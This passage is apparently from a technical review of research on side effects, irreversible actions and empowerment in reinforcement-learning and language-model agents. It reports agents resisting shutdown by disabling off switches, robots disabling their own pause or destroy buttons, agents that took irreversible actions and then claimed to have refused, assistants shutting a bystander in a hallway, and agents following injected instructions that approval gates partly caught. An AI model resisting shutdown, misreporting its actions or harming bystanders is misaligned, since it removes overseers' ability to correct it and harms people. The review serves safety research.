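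Averaging over all states also makes the penalty depend on the size of the damage. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to its starting state. In the box test, it can't do so after pushing the box in either direction, because moving the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the short route, which pushes the box into the corner. The penalty would also be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

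The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested three of them, using a second conveyor belt on which a vase is about to fall off the end and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. With discounted relative reachability (γ = 0.99), their agents behaved as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the sushi | Rescues the vase | Keeps it out of the corner |
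| The state if the agent had never acted | Leaves it | Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break | Keeps it out of the corner |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | Leaves it | Rescues the vase | Keeps it out of the corner |

The agent in the second row collects its reward and then destroys the vase. The vase would have broken without the agent, so each step with the vase intact departs from the baseline and adds a penalty. The agent in the third row receives a penalty only once, when it rescues the vase.

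These results are better than a designer could expect in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights for each method and kept the one with the best hidden safety score, but a designer wouldn't have that score. The formula also compares every state with every other, so a world with a million states would require about a trillion comparisons.

Doing nothing can also be a strange baseline. In a car on a winding road, letting go of the controls leads to a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car has made nothing worse by comparison. In a test with an off switch, agents penalized only for reducing what they could reach disabled the switch when the baseline was never having acted. Under that baseline they would have been shut down and unable to reach anything, so staying on counted as a gain and carried no penalty.

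### Being able to do other jobs

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, charges for gains as well. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real task. It never has to pursue them, but it has to keep its ability to earn them steady:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

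Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could get under auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then acted optimally, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step the vase is intact. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, that adds up to 250 if the vase stays intact and 0 if it is broken, so breaking it changes Q by about 250, regardless of how freely the agent can still move.

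In the experiments, Turner and colleagues made each reward by assigning a random number to every state, without writing one about vases. This can work because an agent with more states to choose from will, on average, find a better one under almost any reward. Destroying things therefore tends to lower many of the Q-values at once. The experiments used 30 random rewards by default, but five were enough.

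They also object to empowerment as a measure of side effects because it depends on how the designer encodes the actions. For example, a robot with a single "fetch the vase" command can fetch it within a five-step horizon. An identical robot that needs fifty motor commands can't, so the vase doesn't count towards its empowerment.

Five gridworlds tested the method against relative reachability with the "never acted" baseline and against an ordinary learning agent:

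| Test | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pushing the box into a corner | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Not bumping into a person | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Not disabling the off switch | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Not returning the rescued vase to the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Not stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An agent that has been shut down can't get any reward, so avoiding shutdown greatly increases the rewards it can attain, and AUP penalizes that increase. AUP therefore combines both of the earlier ideas about empowerment, because it penalizes the agent for losing abilities and for gaining them. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty also discourages changes people would welcome.

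The comparison is weaker evidence about random rewards than it may seem. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. Their AUP planner had a perfect model and looked nine steps ahead. A model-free version disabled the off switch because it compared only single steps, and most of the effect came later.

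The weight λ also has an upper limit. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn no more auxiliary reward, so the fraction equals 1 and the agent receives 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, this reward is negative and the agent never finishes.

### A larger and messier world

These gridworlds had a few dozen states. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley described avoiding side effects as a large, unsolved problem and offered a much harder test. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building or removing patterns of certain colours. Green patterns earn nothing, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed them. The agent can disturb them just by walking past, and the disturbance may spread for a long time.

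Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to this world with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward. They compared the result with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
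|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

It is surprising that one arbitrary number helps at all, and more surprising that the agent sometimes earned more reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning. But they tested the agents on their training levels, and the penalty did not prevent most of the damage on two of the four tasks. A crude penalty for any change from the starting state reduced side effects more in those two, where little moved by itself. But when new cells kept appearing, an agent with the crude penalty usually earned no reward. With a large enough λ, the AUP agent stopped moving.

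That failure still occurs. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome gave zero success in every run, and recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds directly on AUP, replacing the Q-values with any scoring function the designer chooses and adjusting λ while the agent operates, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. The designer no longer has to guess λ, but someone still has to decide what counts as a violation.

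### Leaving the room fit for the next task

A broken vase matters because somebody may want to put flowers in it later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned that thought into a definition. After the current task, the agent may get another one in the same surroundings, and it earns a bonus now for how well it could do it. Each possible future task is to reach some state g, and all are equally likely:

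$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{g} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_g(s)}\right]$$

N_g(s) is the number of steps from s to g on the best route. D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that.

On its own, this bonus has the same fault as maximising empowerment. The agent takes the sushi because some future tasks involve sushi. So Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets the bonus for a future task only when both agents have reached g, so the exponent becomes the larger of their two step counts. If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the idle agent never completes a sushi task. The bonus for that task is then zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to interfere. They prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in every deterministic world, but not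 in worlds with chance.

They compared the bonus with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. The last two columns are puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck on the way:

| Bonus | Sushi taken | Vases broken | Box in corner | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no idle agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
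| Future tasks, idle agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The numbers are averages per episode. A collected coin disappears permanently, so the agent in the second row loses its bonus as soon as it completes its task and then has no incentive to avoid getting boxes stuck. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network scales better, but the agent using it still got about one of the three boxes stuck.

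This experiment is fairer than the 2018 one in one respect, because Krakovna and colleagues didn't need the hidden safety score to choose β. They chose the largest β that still let the agent do its task, or nearly all of it with the neural network.

Krakovna and colleagues also changed their minds about the baseline. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A baseline that skips only the last action penalizes the agent for the future damage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. They recommend comparing with an agent that never left the house, which fixes this.

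But the same baseline made the earlier agent put a rescued vase back on the belt. In a deterministic world, the new bonus gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and the new experiments did not include the vase on the belt. In both the door and vase cases, the agent undoes a consequence of its own action and restores what would have happened without it. People want this for the door but not for the rescued vase, and counting reachable states cannot distinguish the two. Newer methods still leave the choice to the designer. For instance, *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for harm relative to a reference action, which the designer specifies or takes from a baseline policy.

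Treating all future tasks as equally likely also gives trivial tasks as much weight as important ones, the same drawback as with the disconnected keypad.

### Learning what cannot be undone

All of these measures need a way to estimate what the agent could still reach. According to Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, judging whether an action is reversible takes a working knowledge of physics that learning agents usually lack. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, found a simpler signal in the order of events. In an agent's recorded experience, an intact vase always comes before a broken one, whereas a door is sometimes open first and sometimes closed first.

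They train a network on pairs of observations from the same run to predict which came first. For an action a in state s, the score φ̄(s, a) is the estimated probability that s comes after the state the action leads to. It is near ½ if the agent moves back and forth freely and near 0 if it never returns. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\varphi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi(s,a)$$

where φ is the true probability that the agent, behaving as it does now, gets back to s. A score of 0.05 therefore means at most a 10% chance of return.

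This doesn't show that the agent couldn't return if it tried. To rule out a return within K steps, the theory requires that the agent take every action with at least some probability ρ and that the score fall below ρᴷ/2. With ρ = 0.05 and K = 5, the threshold is about 0.00000016, which is too small for a trained network to estimate reliably. In practice, the method relies on the agent having tried enough different things.

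Grinsztajn and colleagues used the score in two ways. They penalized one agent for transitions that looked irreversible. For another, the program rejected any proposed action whose score was too low and drew a new one. In simple synthetic tasks, they obtained policies that never failed and had no side effects, even without the task reward. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines the same measure with rollback.

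The score would detect the swapped vase, because broken vases don't reassemble, regardless of what happens to the sushi. But it treats putting cream in coffee like breaking the cup. The version with a penalty can also reintroduce interference, because it uses two consecutive observations and penalizes the agent if the person eats the sushi between them.

People can identify irreversible states that the order of events doesn't reveal. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on human judgements of which states an agent could still get back from. They needed few judgements, because every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. A person can find the first irreversible state by checking the middle of a run, then the middle of the half that contains it, and so on. A run of 100,000 steps takes about 17 checks. In states the classifier labels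 irreversible, the agent gets a lower reward than the task itself can ever give, and it stops and asks a person to reset the scene.

In a simulated maze, the agent could fall into trenches that it could move around in freely but never leave. Empowerment over a short horizon would miss a large trap like this. Xie and colleagues used about 3,260 questions to label all 200,000 states the agent visited. On two tasks where a robot arm could drop a mug or a peg out of reach, the agent asked for 80 and 124 resets, about one every 25,000 steps. An agent using Grinsztajn and colleagues' classifier needed far more.

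However, the agent asks for help only after the accident. That works if a person can pick the mug up off the floor, but not if the mug has broken. Xie and colleagues also assume that the best way to do a task never includes an irreversible step, so their agent couldn't make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They tested the method only in simulation, and they warn that false alarms are likely when the agent first encounters irreversible states late in training.

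### Files, emails and databases

Most of the newest work on irreversible actions concerns software agents, which use language models to operate other programs. Their side effects often leave their own options unchanged. For example, an agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person can still do everything it could before. Like the power button, the choice of whether to send the file adds at most 1 bit to the agent's empowerment.

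In some *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests, agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, so their own account is a poor safeguard. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. One remedy was a gate that blocks every destructive call until the agent cites evidence from its workspace or the user confirms a second time. With the gate, the rate of harmful over-correction for GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 fell from 41.9% to 11.9%. A written rule asking for the same evidence was better than the gate at preventing false confessions, but slightly worse at protecting the work.

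A gate requires a way to identify destructive calls. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a tool's provider can label it "read-only" or "destructive". *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) places these labels in the same line of research as relative reachability and learned reversibility, and notes that they are only advisory.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 such tools into five classes, ranging from tools that change nothing to tools whose effects nobody can reverse. An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if there is a full record of that state and the agent has the authority to write it back without anyone's help. It is also necessary that no outsider has seen or acted on the change, because people who read a public message, for example, still know what it said after it is deleted. This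 last condition has no counterpart in the gridworlds.

They put 115 of the tools in the most severe class. The labels are rough, since a reviewer who rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, agreed with the draft labels on only 75. The tools' own labels differed from the labels they assigned for 118 of the 481 tools where they could compare the two.

Waghmare and Sufi then replayed recordings of agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model several generations old. Some of these agents had followed malicious instructions hidden in their data, and 29 successful attacks could be linked to a particular action. A gate that requested approval before every change caught 18 of them. A gate that also became stricter about sending anything out once the agent had read data caught all 29, with only nine more approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches depended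 on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Both gates requested approval about 1.6 times per harmless run, which is a lot of requests for a person to take seriously.

Their recovery tests reproduce the problem with the starting-state baseline. An agent edits a file, a colleague then adds a paragraph, and a program undoes the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy. This returns the file to its starting state but deletes the colleague's paragraph. Another program, which merged the versions, kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

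Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* (2026) searches for a way to undo it. It gives each tool call a score between 0 and 1. A call with an exact inverse can score 1. A call that the agent can only compensate for scores lower in proportion to what remains lost, and a call whose effect on the outside world can't be recalled scores 0. For example, a booking that refunds 90% of its price when cancelled scores at most 0.9. The system rejects calls that score too low, so it works like a shield rather than a bonus that a larger reward can outweigh.

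*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses a similar classification to argue that only different tools, such as a booking system that allows cancellation or an email program that waits before sending, can reduce the harm from an irreversible action once the agent has taken it. A better model or prompt can't. A better planner could still put off the irreversible step until it is sure, as the paper's advice to defer such steps implies. The advice about tools also applies to robots. In Shaik and Venkataraman's experiment, the shelf below the table kept every fallen object within the arm's reach without requiring the arm to value its options.

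## When the agent's options conflict with those of people

A switched-off agent can't do anything, so its empowerment is zero, just as it would be at the bottom of a pit. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has the same reason to avoid being switched off as to avoid a pit, even though people may need to switch it off to stop it from doing harm.

An off switch lowers a robot's empowerment even if nobody ends up pressing it. Suppose a robot can reach any of 16 places within its horizon, which gives it 4 bits of empowerment, and there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off before it moves. Its empowerment is then 0.9 × 4, or 3.6 bits, and disabling the switch would restore the other 0.4 bits. A designer could reward the robot for accepting a permanent shutdown, but with an empowerment weight β and a discount factor of 0.99, the reward would have to exceed the 400β in empowerment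 bonus that the robot gives up.

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot with a safety device that turns it off whenever a person comes too close. The robot has zero empowerment within that distance, so if it follows its empowerment, it keeps away from people because of the device that protects them. They also describe a computer game in which a companion character avoided standing in the player's line of fire because its model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting it. Guckelsberger and colleagues, who built the game, made the companion less inclined to flee by having it assume that the player would never kill it. A robot that similarly assumed nobody would use its off switch would tolerate the switch only because of that false belief.

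### Power under most reward functions

Ordinary reward-maximising agents may also resist shutdown, because they can't earn anything while they are off. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

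V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from s. The formula subtracts the reward for s itself, which the agent gets no matter what it does, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state forever, or carry on and then settle permanently in one of three other states. The reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. Once the agent is off, its power is 0.5, the average reward of a single state. If it can still choose among the three, its power is 0.75, the average of the highest of three random numbers. Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a very patient agent does best to avoid shutdown under three-quarters of the reward functions.

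The theorem doesn't depend on this particular distribution. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of assigning its rewards to the states favour the first action as favour the second.

The proof assumes that the world is finite and that the agent observes all of it and behaves optimally. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. The most debatable step is counting every swapped version of a reward function equally, because designers don't choose reward functions at random. If the designer gives the highest reward for being off, an optimal agent switches itself off. The theorem shows that resistance to shutdown doesn't require an unusual reward function, but we can't use it to predict what a particular trained agent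 will do.

Power and empowerment both increase with the number of options, but at different rates:

| Final states the agent can choose from | Power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.63 bits |
| 999 | 0.999 | 9.96 bits |

Power can never exceed 1 in this example, so an agent with 99 options has little to gain from more. Empowerment increases by 1 bit each time the number of options doubles, so an agent that maximises it always gains from doubling them again. Power also takes the whole future into account, whereas empowerment only covers the time up to the horizon.

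The agent's motive is the more important difference for safety. An optimal agent in Turner, Smith and colleagues' theorem gathers options only if they help it earn its reward, and under many reward functions they don't. An empowerment maximiser is rewarded for the options themselves, so its incentive to avoid shutdown follows directly from its objective, without any assumption about which rewards are typical.

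### Do universal learners maximise empowerment?

An argument from 2025 makes a stronger claim about reward-maximising agents. It concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, which considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans perfectly. No computer could run it. A variant called Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Its rule for choosing actions includes the term

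$$\lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\zeta(a \mid h)}$$

where π* is the optimal policy, ζ is the agent's prediction of its own behaviour and h is its history so far. The argument equates this term with a variational form of empowerment. It concludes that a universal learner ends up maximising its empowerment, and that even an agent driven purely by curiosity would seek power, for example by acquiring laboratory equipment and computers.

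The mathematics doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The logarithm, averaged over the optimal policy's actions, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π* and ζ, which shrinks to zero as the agent learns. In the variational lower bound, zero divergence means that the estimate of mutual information is accurate, but the mutual information itself may still be small. Suppose the only reward in the world is for sitting in a locked cupboard. A universal learner that discovers this will go in and stay there. It then predicts its own behaviour perfectly, so the divergence is zero, but its empowerment is also zero.

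The power theorem suggests that universal learners may still seek control in the many environments where control helps them earn reward. A curious agent may well seek laboratory equipment too, simply to run experiments.

### Three channels instead of three laws

If an agent's own empowerment conflicts with people's control over it, a designer can have the agent protect people's empowerment instead. Salge and Polani proposed this as a substitute for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Robots would struggle to apply a word like "harm", so Salge and Polani replaced each law with a channel capacity:

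| Quantity | Channel | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | From the person's actions to what the person senses | The robot protects the person and stays out of the way |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the person's actions to what the robot senses | The robot stays within the person's influence and responds reliably |
| Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to what the robot senses | The robot keeps itself in working order |

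In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in the way. If the person is too far from the beam to reach it within the horizon, blocking it doesn't increase their empowerment. When the robot is far from both the person and the beam, moving to a neighboring position doesn't change human empowerment either, so a greedy robot wouldn't come to help.

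Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it. With the safety device, transfer empowerment was highest in a ring at the stopping distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping forward. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it could see the person, and transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear view of them. A person could learn to direct such a robot by gesture.

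The ring is also where the robot's own empowerment starts to fall. Salge and Polani point out that shared control is limited, so if the person fully determines where the robot goes, the robot has no control over it. What the robot does then depends on how the designer weights its own empowerment against transfer empowerment. In the example of the robot with 4 bits, a working off switch adds 1 bit of transfer empowerment, because the person can choose between on and off. If p is the chance that someone presses it, the switch reduces the robot's own empowerment by 4p bits. With equal weights, the robot leaves the switch alone if p is below 25% and disables it if p is higher, which is when people are most likely to need it.

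A strict order of priority like Asimov's wouldn't work either. Two actions nearly always differ slightly in human empowerment, so the robot would almost never consider the other two quantities. The companion in the computer game used a weighted sum of the three. When enemies threatened both characters, it first escaped its own death while the player took minor damage, then rescued the player and finally defended itself. Salge and Polani defend this sequence because the player suffers only a small injury and keeps a useful companion. They suspect that a robot maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon would preserve itself and respond to people without separate incentives. Over a short horizon, it would miss slow harms and might oppose rules that restrict people now to protect them later, such as environmental laws.

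The companion wouldn't follow the player into a narrow corridor when it maximised only its own empowerment, but it did once the researchers added transfer empowerment. They used the channel from the companion's actions to the player's senses, but Salge and Polani prefer the opposite direction, because a robot that maximises its influence over what a person senses has a reason to take control away from that person.

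### Assistance without guessing the goal

An assistant usually has to infer what a person wants, and if it guesses wrong, it may work against them. Du and colleagues proposed in *AvE* (2020) that the assistant should instead increase the person's ability to control the environment, or empowerment. To reduce computation, they simulated the person moving at random and used the variance of the final positions as a proxy for empowerment.

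Variance and empowerment can rank situations differently. Suppose one person can reach positions 0 and 10 on a line, and another can reach 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If each person is equally likely to end up in any of these positions, the variance is 25 for the first and 2 for the second, but the first has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 2.32 bits. A strong wind that blows a person about at random also raises the variance, although it gives them no control.

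Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use mutual information directly. Their assistant maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(A^H_t;\, S^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

where Aᴴ is the person's action and S⁺ is the state a random number of steps later. They estimate it much as EELMA later did for language-model agents, by subtracting a score that ignores the person's action from one that includes it. The result is effective empowerment, so it needn't protect options that the person never uses.

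They also prove a link between this quantity and the person's reward. If 𝓔 is the value of the objective, J is the person's average reward and κ measures how reliably the person chooses better actions, then for a long enough horizon

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\kappa}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

For a given κ, making 𝓔 four times as large doubles the reward the person is guaranteed on average. This result assumes that the person's possible goals cover all states evenly, much like the isotropic rewards in Ji and colleagues' proof, and that the person could eventually reach every state from the start. The second assumption is convenient for a proof, but it leaves out the concern that an assistant may make some states unreachable.

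In the first test, a simulated person had to reach a goal in a grid while the assistant moved blocks. With two blocks, the new method and AvE eventually did about equally well, though AvE learned faster. With more blocks, the new method did much better and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The second test used *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated person. The scores were:

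| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues' method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method had the highest score in all three kitchens. Reward inference did no better than random in one kitchen and far worse in another, which supports the case for not guessing what people want. But the scores measure help with cooking, so they wouldn't show whether the assistant had taken away options the person didn't need for this task.

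In one example, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the person's lead instead of finishing the meal that was closest to ready, which is reassuring in an assistant even if it sometimes delays a meal.

Myers and colleagues name several risks of an assistant that maximizes people's empowerment. It might discourage a couple from having a child, because parents can no longer go on holiday wherever they like. If it can limit its own observations, it might also learn to cheat on the objective. And someone could reverse the objective's sign to get an assistant that disempowers people, such as political opponents.

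### The bystander in the hallway

Most of this work involves one assistant and one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adds a bystander whom the assistant isn't trying to help. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and in some grids they must touch a key first. They don't compete, and both can stand on the goal at once. The assistant doesn't know their goals and maximises only the user's empowerment.

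The researchers tested four grids in which the assistant had different abilities:

| What the assistant can do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Walk, and push or pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into a hallway and shut the bystander in |
| Walk, and only push boxes | The user gained less, but the bystander lost about as much |
| Move any box without having a body | The bystander lost empowerment |
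| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more and more often during training |

In the first grid, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no reason to. When it could only push, the damage could be permanent. Freezing the bystander probably helped the user because a moving bystander gets in the user's way and makes the results of the user's actions harder to predict. The outcome was similar when the assistant maximised AvE's variance or either of two measures of how many states the user could reach.

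Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goal in the first grid to make 110 versions. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box. All 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the same hallway that one box can block, so the 96% rate applies only to this floor plan.

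A later version of the paper, titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds 400 random 5-by-5 layouts. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of them when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it helped the user reach a known goal. So the problem arises from helping one person in a shared space, and maximising empowerment caused less of it than pursuing the user's goal directly. These rates are not estimates for real homes or hospitals, because the program that generated the layouts started the user in a spot that boxes could close off and kept the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest route. This ensured that the user needed help and the bystander had empowerment to lose.

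The later version also includes a theorem that gives a lower bound on the bystander's loss. Suppose an assistant chooses actions that hurt the bystander more often than a reference assistant does, by a discounted total of η extra choices, and each extra choice takes at least δ bits from the bystander. If everything else the assistant does gives back at most ε bits, the bystander loses at least ηδ − ε bits. For example, if η is 3, δ is 0.5 and ε is 1, the loss is at least half a bit. The theorem adds up losses more than it explains them, since one still has to watch the assistant to find η.

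The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the 106 affected layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. It also significantly increased the bystander's reward and reduced the user's. In one layout the researchers illustrate, both people still did much better than with a random assistant, so the user kept some of the benefit. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on whom the assistant is supposed to serve. A nurse's robot should not shut a patient in a room to save the nurse a few steps, but the nurse won't use a robot that doesn't help.

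The sum can't reliably protect a bystander either. If the user gains 3 bits and the bystander loses 1, the sum goes up by 2, even if that 1 bit was the only choice the bystander had.

### Counting the goals people could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that gives extra weight to the people with the least power. They measure person h's power by the goals that person could achieve:

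$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^2$$

V_h(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they wanted to, given their limited rationality and how the robot and other people behave. The robot doesn't try to find out which goal the person has. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of power, but someone who can reach each of four goals only half the time has log₂(4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits.

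The robot then tries to keep the sum of 2^(−W_h) over all people low, now and in the future. Suppose the user and the bystander start with 1 bit each, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the robot raises the user to 4 bits and reduces the bystander to 0, the sum becomes 0.06 + 1 = 1.06, which is worse. No further increase in the user's power could bring the sum back down to 1 while the bystander has no choice left.

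That protection can fail once two people benefit. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum starts at 1.5. If two of them rise to 4 bits and the third drops to 0, the sum falls to 1.125, so the robot goes ahead. The follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), gives the general rule. If the robot sums 2^(−ξW_h) instead, the gains of up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who start with 1 bit can't outweigh one person's loss of their last bit. Protecting that person against a thousand others requires ξ to be about 10.

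The 2026 paper derives the formulas from stated axioms and works out what the robot would do in several small cases, including how many options to offer a person. An ordinary empowerment maximiser would offer as many as possible, but this robot accounts for people making more mistakes with a longer menu. If b measures how reliably someone chooses what they want, the best number is about eᵇ − 1, which is 19 options for b = 3. In the paper's model, a person offered 19 options gets what they wanted only about 53% of the time, and the share is never far above half for larger b. The menu the robot would choose is therefore still too long for a person who cares about getting the right thing.

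The robot also asks for confirmation before it acts irreversibly. With a 10% chance of error at each step and a slight penalty for delay, it does best to ask once. This raises the person's chance of getting what they ordered, discounted for the delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. A second request would lower it slightly, because the person might make a mistake while confirming.

Shutdown remains a problem, though for a different reason. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It also disables the pause button if it thinks people are too likely to use either button, or if its help adds a great deal to their power. Such a robot therefore becomes harder to stop as it believes itself more useful, but that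 belief might be wrong, and an off switch is meant to protect people from such errors.

The two researchers list other unwanted incentives. The robot might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate. It might do research that only it can understand and so gain more power than the people it is helping. They suggest that the robot should favour actions that score higher on the measure without always choosing the highest, in case the measure leaves out something important. They also call for independent attempts to break the approach.

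In the only experiment, from the 2025 paper, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. It had no information about where the person wanted to go. The 2026 paper leaves further tests to a companion paper.

### What a simulated person can't do

A single simulation is enough to refute a general claim. The box in the hallway, for example, shows that maximising a user's empowerment can harm others, and the grid is small enough to see why. Small simulations are also good for comparing methods under identical conditions, as Myers and colleagues did in their simulated kitchens.

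The simulations provide much weaker evidence that an assistant is safe. An assistant with a true success rate of only 55% would still succeed five times out of five about one time in twenty. The modelled people are also easier for an assistant to deal with than real ones. Yang and colleagues' user and bystander follow fixed shortest-path rules, and neither can push the box back or tell the assistant to stop. Myers and colleagues' cook imitates recorded human play. Neither simulation covers a person who comes to depend on the assistant, learns to exploit it or resents its help.

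The simulated people also have few options to lose. Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment from a person's position alone, assuming everyone moves at random after the first step. An assistant could read the bystander's letters or spend their money without changing the estimate. Du and colleagues did test AvE with real people in a simulated remote-control task, which is a better test of whether the help is welcome. But the task involved only a single operator, so it can't show what happens to bystanders.

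### Empowerment as a goal for advanced AI

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment Is (Almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the most ambitious case for human empowerment as a goal for AI systems far more capable than people. Cannell starts from the same tendency as the power theorem: agents with very different long-term goals all benefit from staying alive and gaining resources and options. An AI system that works to increase humanity's options would therefore serve almost any long-term goal people have, so nobody would need to write down human values in full. The "almost" in the title allows for short-term values, such as pleasure, which may not increase people's future options.

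Human empowerment is an attractive objective because it is probably easier to specify than human values, and because an AI system that pursued it would have a strong reason not to kill or imprison people, which rules out many of the worst outcomes.

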